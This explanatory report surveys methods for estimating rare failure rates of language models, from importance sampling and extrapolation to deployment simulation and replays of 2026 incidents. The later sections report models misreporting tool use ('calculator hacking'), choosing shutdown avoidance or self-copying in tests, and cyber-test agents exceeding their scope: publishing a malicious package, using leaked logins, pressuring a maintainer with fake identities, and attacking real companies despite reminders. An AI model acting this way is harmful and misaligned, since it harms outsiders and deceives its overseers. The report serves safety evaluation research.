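Yang and colleagues tried to estimate much lower probabilities. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model so that the event becomes common, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. Training needs a signal before the event has ever occurred, so they use a substitute that changes smoothly. If the event is that a certain word appears, the substitute is that word's average log-probability. The program strengthens the penalty whenever the effective sample size falls below a target.

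The substitute signal can be broader than the event. If an agent must first gain permission and then delete data, a signal for the deletion command would also favour attempts without permission, which merely waste samples. A signal that misses some of the ways the event happens is worse, because training will neglect those cases and they may never appear in the sample. Yang's team warns that the effective sample size can look adequate even when such cases are missing.

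The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with about 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a chosen word somewhere in 10 to 50 tokens of text. This is not a realistic harm, but its probability can be measured accurately. In each run, the researchers added up the probability that the model gave the word at each step, stopping if it appeared, rather than counting only the runs in which it appeared. The average of this sum over ordinary runs equals the probability of the event, and even runs without the word contribute to it. The reference values computed this way had relative errors of about 1% for the rarest events.

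The team judged each method by how many samples it needed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For 50-token GPT-2 texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples and ordinary sampling about 92 million. Training added a lot of computing time, but Iterative Unalignment still used about 950 times less overall than ordinary sampling.

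Ordinary sampling fails this test mainly when it finds no instances of the event, because an estimate of zero is off by an infinite factor. It therefore needs about 3/p samples, as in the rule of three. A factor of ten is also a loose standard. With 128 samples per estimate, the typical 95% error for the rarest GPT-2 events was a factor of about 15, so a true rate of one in 100 million could be estimated as high as one in seven million or as low as one in 1.5 billion.

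Training is worthwhile only for rare events. The table shows results for five events in which GPT-2 had to produce three given words in order within ten tokens. The last column is the computing time of ordinary sampling divided by that of Iterative Unalignment, including its training.

| Probability of the event | Ordinary samples needed | Samples needed after training | Saving in computing time |
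|---|---|---|---|
| One in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| One in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| One in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| One in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| One in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

When the three words could appear in any order, the largest saving in computing time fell to a factor of 11. The trained copy had to cover more ways for the event to happen, which made the weights harder to control. An agent can usually take a harmful action in far more ways than three words can be ordered.

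Yang's team also found that mean squared relative error, a common measure, can make bad estimates look good. For an event with a probability of about one in ten billion, the estimates were scattered and usually too low, yet this event showed the largest apparent improvement over ordinary sampling. An estimate that is far too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, while an estimate that is 100 times too high has one of 9,801. Because low estimates are more dangerous than high ones in safety testing, the researchers measured errors in powers of ten instead.

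They did not compare their method with that of Angell's team, which needs examples of the harmful behaviour to set up the less safe version. Such examples are hard to find at these probabilities. The two results come from very different tests, so the larger saving does not show that Iterative Unalignment would be better at estimating the probability of harmful answers.

### Extrapolating from a mixture of two models

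In 2026, Francisco Pernice of MIT and Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire proposed Logit Path Extrapolation, a method that uses no weights. It measures the failure rate in mixtures of the original model and a less safe version, then extrapolates to the rate in the original.

A logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. At each token, the method combines the two models' logits:

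mixed logit = α × (original's logit) + (1 − α) × (less safe version's logit).

At α = 1 the mixture is the original, and at α = 0 it is the less safe version. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the less safe version in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers each time, until at least half are harmful.
2. Move back towards the original, sampling up to 100 answers at each value of α.
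3. Stop at the first value where no answer is harmful.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the measured rates and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose 10% of answers are harmful at α = 0.7 and 1% at α = 0.8. Each increase of 0.1 in α divides the rate by ten, so extending the line gives an estimate of 0.1% at α = 0.9 and 0.01% for the original model, where α = 1.

Small errors in the measured rates grow with each step. If the evaluators happen to see two harmful answers in 100 at α = 0.8 instead of one, each step appears to divide the rate by only five, and the estimate for the original model becomes 0.08%, eight times as high. The stopping rule makes such overestimates more likely because it discards values of α at which no answer was harmful. When the true rate is 1%, samples of 100 answers with at least one harmful answer have an average of 1.6 harmful answers.

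*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that needs labelled answers from only one mixture. It uses token probabilities to calculate how quickly each answer would become more or less likely as the mixture changes, which gives the slope of the line at that point. If the true relationship is curved, the error in the logarithm is about half the curvature times the squared distance to the target, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error.

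### What the 30-fold saving measures

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, using a version of the model with its tendency to refuse removed. They sampled 100,000 answers from the original model to each of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers. They then took the prompts that yielded no harmful answer in 100 attempts and split them by whether the model had complied at least once in 100,000.

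The researchers measured how well each method told these two groups apart using AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher estimate to a random prompt from the first group than to one from the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Logit Path Extrapolation matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and outperformed importance sampling.

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. If the method overestimated every probability by a factor of 100, its AUROC would be the same. The result therefore shows that the method can find prompts worth further testing, but not how accurate the estimated probabilities are. Pernice and Aranguri also plotted extrapolated rates against measured ones for individual prompts, but the 30-fold saving does not come from that comparison.

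Some prompts may be in the wrong group. A prompt with a true rate of one harmful answer in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing none in 100,000 attempts, and a single judge error can misplace a safe prompt.

The comparison with importance sampling also has a weakness. Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the version without refusals, whereas Angell's team had mixed in the original model and switched to it partway through to keep the importance weights stable. Extrapolation may also be better than the method Angell's team used, but this experiment did not test that.

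### If the less safe version fails differently

A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post objected that the two models might fail in different ways. In the reader's example, the original model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million conversations and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe version often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon", so only "numbskull" becomes more common as evaluators mix in more of that version. Extending the line back to the original model then gives an estimate of one insult in a million conversations, although the original insults the user about 11 times as often.

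Measuring more mixtures would reveal the problem only with an impractical number of samples. The line would bend only where "numbskull" has become about as rare as "buffoon", at a rate of around one in 100,000, and evaluators extrapolate to avoid measuring rates that low.

The reader suggested limiting the factor by which the mixture can raise any token's probability above the original model's. With a limit of 2, a token with a probability of 0.001 could rise to at most 0.002. The product of the limits over all tokens would bound how much more likely any event could become. But over 100 tokens, a constant limit of 2 allows an increase by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so the reader proposed varying the limit and allowing increases only where they matter.

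The researchers called this a nice idea but said it was closer to importance sampling, since it is a way to choose which distribution to sample from. That description is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to extrapolation. The reader agreed that the idea was related to importance sampling but maintained that the limit might also help extrapolation, if the straight-line pattern still held.

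Importance sampling has the same weakness, as the pasted salaries showed, but it is correct on average. Evaluators can also reduce the problem by drawing some complete outputs from the original model. If they draw a tenth of all outputs this way and calculate the weights for the combined sample, no weight can exceed 10. Mixing the models token by token, as Angell's team did, limits the ratio for each token, but the product of those ratios can still be very large.

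In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the second model by sampling only from the original, using a form of splitting. Their program groups partial answers by signals inside the model, copies those in rare groups and drops some from common ones. The copies share the group's total weight, so the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups. Evaluators who change their definition of harm can reuse the same samples, whereas a less safe version built for the old definition may miss some of the newly included failures. How many samples the method saves depends on the signals, and the estimate from a single test can still be far off.

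### Do these methods work for agents?

None of these methods has been shown to work on multi-step agents. Angell's team tested single answers from models that do not write out reasoning first, and Yang's longest texts were 50 tokens. Pernice and Aranguri point out that their procedure could use any pass/fail check, including one on a conversation with several turns, but they tested single answers to fixed prompts.

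The mathematics of importance sampling does extend to agents. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the model's outputs and of the environment's responses. If both versions work in the same environment, its response probabilities cancel:

w(run) = Π P(output at step t) / Q(output at step t).

Evaluators therefore don't need to know how likely a website was to return a particular page. Angell and colleagues give this formula for conversations with a simulated user but leave the experiment to future work. The practical obstacle is that a run can contain thousands of tokens, and the weights can become useless after far fewer.

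Extrapolation avoids the unstable weights, but it relies on a straight-line pattern observed in one small model's answers, which may not hold for an agent that makes a series of decisions. Both approaches also need a version of the model in which the failure being measured is common. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests will comply with more of them, but it may be no more likely to attach the wrong folder by mistake. To measure such accidents, evaluators would need a version that makes the same kinds of careless mistakes as the original.

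Testers would also need both models' token probabilities, which outside testers of closed models often lack. They would have to run the tests in an isolated environment, because they would be giving tools to a model chosen because it does harm more often.

Branching could reduce the problem of length. Evaluators could restore the office agent to the point just after it attached the folder, let the less safe version write only the next action, and then let the original continue. The weight would cover that one action instead of the whole run, and the result would estimate the state's branch risk. None of these research groups has tested this combination.

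## Forecasts of deployment failures from evaluation scores

Developers can use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment. On held-out test prompts, most such forecasts have come within a factor of ten. But they can be far too low when users send a rare kind of prompt that the test lacked. OpenAI has also compared predicted failure rates with the rates it observed after release. Neither line of work has tested whether near-miss rates predict deployment failures better than pass/fail counts do.

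### What Jones and colleagues measured

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from the elicitation probabilities of many prompts. For a deployment of n prompts, they forecast three quantities:

- the elicitation probability of the worst prompt
- the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5
- the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every prompt once.

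Their main experiments used requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. To save computation, the researchers usually calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence by multiplying its token probabilities. This takes a single pass through the model, even if the probability is one in a trillion. But the model could give the same information in other words, so this probability understates the chance of a harmful answer. In some tests they measured the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. In others they sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained the key word.

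### Why the highest scores fall on a line

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper limit, so it can keep rising at a steady rate as the number of prompts grows.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, this share shrinks by the same factor with every extra unit of score. Its logarithm then follows a straight line with a negative slope a:

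ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random quantities. The chance that none of n prompts scores above ψ is

(1 − S(ψ))ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·S(ψ)).

Substituting the straight line for S gives a Gumbel distribution, which moves up by a fixed amount each time n grows tenfold. By a general theorem, if the rescaled maximum of many independent draws settles into a fixed shape, that shape belongs to one of three families, including the Gumbel. The theorem does not determine which family fits a language model. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the steady fall in models' prediction errors as training grows, and then check the fit on data.

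To make a forecast, evaluators take the ten highest scores from a test of m prompts. They assign the highest a share of 1/(m + 1), the next 2/(m + 1), and so on. They fit a line to the logarithms of these shares and solve it for the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

### A forecast for a million prompts

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 prompts. One prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the worst has 0.1%. For simplicity, the line here runs through these two points instead of being fitted to ten. Between them, −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. Equal steps in the score multiply −log p by equal factors, so every further tenfold increase in prompts also multiplies it by three quarters.

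| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p of the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The line also gives the probabilities of the prompts below the worst one. If the model answered each of the million prompts once, the riskiest 10,000 would together produce about five failures. At least one failure would be almost certain, although no single prompt would be likely to cause one. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the chance of at least one failure could be high even when every elicitation probability was low. A pass/fail test of the same 1,000 prompts with no failures would be much less informative, because the rule of three would still allow up to 3,000 failures in the million.

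The forecast depends heavily on the top few scores. If the worst test prompt had a probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million prompts would be 15%. If it had a probability of 0.05%, the forecast would be 1.4%. Fitting the line to ten scores makes the forecast more stable, but it still varies with which prompts happen to be in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues ran the misuse experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 held-out prompts. In separate experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, and forecast how often the worst of many system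 prompts would lead to the misaligned choice.

The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores and calculated the maximum from that curve, so ordinary prompts influenced the fit as much as risky ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
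| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line was more accurate than the bell curve in every row, but an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. About 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the bell curve's in 72%.

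The errors for misaligned choices were small partly because some cases were easy to forecast, as a system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned choice likely. When no system prompt in the test had given that choice a probability above 0.5, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve.

The most realistic experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10,000 prompts in the deployment set. Forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for the assumption that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. When the worst prompt's probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast exceeded 0.5 three times out of four.

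The researchers also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should buy many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

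All these deployments were simulated. The held-out prompts came from the same generator as the test prompts, and no users were involved.

### When the test lacks the worst kind of prompt

The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts and that the tail's shape is visible in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined both assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

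The forecast was too low for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, and at the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true probability for the worst prompt was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. These conditions were less favorable to the method than those of Jones and colleagues, who used at least 100 test prompts and did not select the worst deployment size. But people really wrote these prompts, and the test and deployment prompts still came from the same collection.

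The paper divides the error into parts with different causes. One is the luck of the draw, which tends to make forecasts slightly too high when evaluators use ten scores. Another is curvature: if the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can miss in either direction. The most dangerous is a rare kind of prompt that the test happens not to contain. If such prompts make up a share ε of the total, the chance that a test of m prompts has none while a deployment of n has at least one is

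(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

If a kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts will include none of that kind and a deployment of a million will include at least one. A line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them.

Evaluators can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin. In one analysis of the offensive-word score, Schwarzer and Niekum made each deployment ten times as large as its test. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, those from 5,000 were slightly too high, and those from 25,000 were much too high. They also prove that two collections of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have arbitrarily different worst cases. Evidence that test prompts resemble real ones on average therefore does little to support a forecast of the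 worst case.

Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their own estimates, using 25 wordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 prompts to the test set and the rest to the deployment set, and concluded that their estimates can be used to model the risk of unseen prompts. If they assigned the wordings individually, nearly every request appeared in both sets, so few deployment prompts made a new request. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

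Parulekar and Liu suggest that their splitting estimates could supply the probabilities for the forecast. But their method averages over random prompts, and the line requires a separate probability for each prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the line fits better. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. In their first attempt with toxic prompts, forecast errors fell at all four model sizes, but the trained models they checked mostly answered ordinary prompts with asterisks. Forecasts can therefore improve because the model has stopped working. A gentler form of training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three and left normal answers intact.

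### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Developers may already have seen the rare dangerous situations, because earlier versions of the system failed in them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea at DeepMind to two simulated agents, a car driver and a humanoid. The finished humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training had taken 300,000 episodes, so learning to predict falls from the finished humanoid's falls alone would have required more episodes than training did.

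The team instead trained a neural network on the records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The network predicted the probability of failure f from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, which gave a learned estimate of branch risk at the start of a run. To find a failure, the researchers drew many starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability.

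To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling. They sampled each starting condition with probability proportional to √f, where f is its predicted risk of failure, and reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A track with a predicted risk of 1% was ten times as likely to be tested as one with a risk of 0.01%. Using the square root gives the smallest error if the predictions are correct.

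| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid: find one fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The rate estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Estimating a rate saved less than finding a failure because an estimate has to cover all the ways an agent fails, whereas a search can stop after finding one.

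The researchers also used both methods to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Under random testing, 36 of the agents never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The agent chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. This is good evidence that risk predictions can add to pass/fail results, but the predictor learned from actual failures rather than near misses. It also works only if the final agent fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. The team also tried a simpler method, which was to rerun the exact situations in which earlier versions had failed. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures, even though the agent could still fall.

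### The highest probability as a live warning

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic. This maximum would show how close the model had come to failing, and developers could use the line to forecast how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. Live prompts would reveal changes in use that a fixed test set misses. The researchers did not test the idea.

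An alarm should depend on how the record compares with the forecast, not on whether it rises, because a record can only go up. In the worked example, it should climb from 0.1% at the thousandth prompt to 5.4% at the millionth even if neither the model nor its users change. Reaching 5.4% after only 10,000 prompts would deserve attention, since the line implies about a 1% chance of this.

The highest failure probability also doesn't reflect the total risk from many prompts that each have a small chance of failure. If each of a million prompts had a failure probability of one in 100,000, the highest probability would be only 0.001%, but the model would fail about ten times. Developers would also need to track the sum of the probabilities.

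The measurement may be too expensive, since sampling 100 answers to every live prompt would make the service cost about 100 times as much to run. Checking a small random share of prompts would be less expensive but would probably miss the rare dangerous one. Calculating the probability of a fixed harmful sentence takes little compute, but developers would have to know in advance which sentence to look for. The highest of millions of noisy estimates will also be too high unless developers resample the prompts that produce new highs.

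### Rates predicted before release and observed afterwards

The most direct comparison with real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast, which the researchers compared with the share the same grader found in real replies after release.

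This is a form of branching resampling that samples one single-turn continuation from each intermediate state. The states are off-policy because the earlier model wrote its side of the conversation.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts for GPT-5.4 with about 700,000 real conversations. The team registered the forecasts in March 2026, before release, and revised them in April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The paper reports that, across this and earlier releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

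The simulation did about as well as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The team had predicted that the simulation would do better. It did for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The simulation was more useful where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and did better in 8 of those 11 cases.

The simulation also did better than OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which had caused misbehaviour in the past. It gave the more accurate rate for six of the nine behaviours that both covered. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues do not treat the result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Over three releases, the rates of these nine behaviours changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The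 simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with seven for the challenging prompts.

A pass/fail test can fail to predict failures in deployment, as it did for support for extremism. All four models had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts, so the test could not have predicted any change in real use. Yet the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The size of the increase is uncertain because the lower figure is based on only about two cases.

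The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. To find the cause, the team restarted GPT-5.4 from its own conversations, where the simulated and real rates should have matched. They often differed, so the simulated environment was the main source of error. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

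An agent's environment is harder to copy because the agent may call hundreds of tools. In a test on 120,000 runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents, another model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the simulator was given access to the original run, the code and past tool responses.

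Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat as a partial substitute. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, so the most serious harms may be too rare for it. The company has still begun using it in release decisions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor. OpenAI has also built tests from incidents with a long-running model, and reports that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in production. This supports using such tests to improve a model, but it does not forecast how often the model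 will fail.

### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies tests whether near-miss rates predict failures in use better than pass/fail counts do. Jones and colleagues used continuous probabilities but simulated the deployment, while Williams and colleagues observed real use but gave each reply a yes/no label. A study could easily combine the two designs by restarting the new model several times from each real conversation, forecasting its failure rate from the results, and checking the forecast after release.

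Both methods would need the same amount of computation, including the judge's. In the experiment with whole answers, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of up to 1,000 test prompts. With the same 100,000 answers, they could have tested 100,000 different prompts once each, ten times as many as in the largest deployment set. The larger sample would have been more likely to include a rare kind of prompt. Repeated sampling might still forecast better, but the experiment can't show this.

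Before looking at any outcomes, the evaluators would have to fix both forecasts, the near-miss threshold, the horizon and the judge. They would also need a rule for converting a near-miss rate into a failure rate, based on branch risks or on earlier releases. The pass/fail forecast should get equal care. If K of N runs fail, Williams and colleagues forecast (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is about 0.05% instead of zero when none of 1,000 runs fail. A third forecast that uses both near misses and pass/fail counts would show whether near misses improve on the counts alone.

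After release, the evaluators should count failures by any route, and they need enough use to observe some.

Finally, they need a rule for scoring the forecasts. The logarithmic score that Williams and colleagues used rewards honest probabilities. If a forecast gives a failure probability of p, and K of N runs then fail, its score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

where lower is better. With ten failures in a million runs, the correct forecast of one in 100,000 scores 125. A forecast ten times too low scores 139, and one ten times too high scores 192. The rule thus punishes false alarms more than false reassurance, although false reassurance is usually worse for safety. Evaluators should therefore also report how often each method was too low, and by what factor.

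Researchers should also score forecasts of rare and common failures separately. Williams and colleagues averaged the score over all 20 behaviours, which gave the common ones far more influence. Compared with using the previous model's rates, the simulation did worse on made-up facts, which occurred in 322 of 100,000 replies, and better on extremism, but the loss was about 70 times as large as the gain. A method could get a better average score by predicting common errors well, even if it missed every serious harm.

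## Replays of real incidents in 2026

In 2026, several AI models taking cybersecurity tests attacked companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later restarted models from points in the recorded runs to see how often they would act the same way. These replays applied branching resampling to harm that had already begun. In one case, they showed that a model's decision to stop, which looked reassuring in the transcript, had been unlikely. The replays could not show how often a model would fail in new runs, and they gave conflicting results when other models continued the same transcripts.

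### The incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents with Claude models, seven runs in all. The incidents happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a piece of secret data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

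- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, then used login details that leaked from one of the systems that installed it to enter a company's database.
- An internal research model lost access to its assigned target and broke into an unrelated system nearby. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name, and downloaded and altered user records. It made the same mistake in four runs.
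- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up on a task that had become impossible. The command for doing so failed, and the model went on to break into an outsider's machine.

Anthropic replayed only the first three.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate test of seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

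In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, so this counts as a blocked attempt. The model kept trying until it ran out of tokens, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of 21%. The 95% interval is 11% to 35% if the runs are treated as independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used, so one failure could make the next more likely. In some runs, faulty instructions also ruled out the intended solution. This does not fully explain the behaviour, since UK AISI also saw it in some correctly configured runs, but it means the 21%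 applies to this test with its faults and not to cybersecurity work in general.

### A stop that rarely happened again

After several hundred actions on its neighbours' systems, the internal research model came across the real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from the point where it found the name and followed each continuation for up to ten actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of them. If the harmful event is a continued attack, the branch risk at that point was therefore about 0.95.

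The run does not count as a near miss, because the model had already broken into a system. In the replays, the model usually did not stop once it saw that a target was real, though a reader of the transcript could easily have concluded that it does.

Anthropic then edited the transcript to find out what the decision depended on. In some versions it changed details about the company, and in others it added a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning.

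| Change to the transcript | Continuations that stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning starts by saying the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning starts by saying the target is real | 100% |

A neutral sentence more than doubled the stopping rate, so the last row's 100% should be compared with 14%, not 5.5%. The effect is still very large. However, the inserted sentence is off-policy text, and it gives the model a conclusion it rarely reached on its own. When Anthropic replayed an earlier stretch, in which the model was working out whether the internet it could reach was real, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated. The 100% therefore measures how often the model stops when its reasoning already contains the right answer, not how often it would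 reach that answer itself.

The options open to the model also affected its behavior. In another replay, Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible, an option the original run had not offered. The model gave up within four turns in every continuation restarted from the point where it had lost its target.

### Whether small chances of stopping add up

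Ten actions is a small part of a run of more than 1,300. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point may still be likely to stop eventually if its decisions are fairly independent, but could continue indefinitely if they are strongly correlated. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The two cases lead to very different forecasts. Divide the next 200 actions into 20 blocks of ten. If every block brings a new and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the probability that the model stops somewhere in the 200 actions is

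1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68.

If the decisions are fully correlated, the continuations that will ever stop do so in the first block, and the probability stays at 5.5%.

A mixture of the two is also possible. Suppose half of the continuations never stop, while the other half have an 11% chance of stopping in each block. The rate in the first block is again 5.5%, but over 200 actions the probability is

0.5 × (1 − 0.89²⁰) ≈ 0.45.

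Longer replays could distinguish these cases. Evaluators could take 200 continuations that were still attacking after ten actions and follow them for ten more. About 11 would stop if decisions were independent, and none would if they were fully correlated. The mixture would take much longer to identify, because about ten would stop in this second block of ten actions, nearly the same as with independent decisions. By the twentieth block, only about 1% of the remaining continuations would stop.

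All three calculations assume that a given continuation's chance of stopping stays the same throughout the run, except where full correlation reduces it to zero. New evidence could raise that chance, and the Mythos 5 replays suggest that a model's own activity can lower it.

### Evidence that changed the reasoning but not the actions

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from two points early in its run, one where the model was still exploring what it could reach and one where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. The researchers added either signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, or signs that they were fake, and sampled five turns.

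At the second point, the signs of reality made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, from about 11% of continuations to 88%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it had. At the first point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89%. The evidence had no significant effect on the model's actions at either point, so an evaluator who judged only its reasoning would have wrongly reported that it had become much more careful.

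Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and not a replica, made a clear difference. When Anthropic added this line, the model never published the package by its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. The estimate of branch risk therefore depends on whether the harmful event is defined as publication by that route or as any attempt to publish.

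In another replay, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point where they restarted it.

| Turns since the reminder | Continuations that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the transcript after three turns, so the model still had access to it. The model's own actions since the reminder seem to have influenced it more than the reminder did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also found it in the other two incidents. If the same effect applies to stopping in general, a model becomes less likely to stop the longer it continues, and the 68% figure for the internal model is too optimistic.

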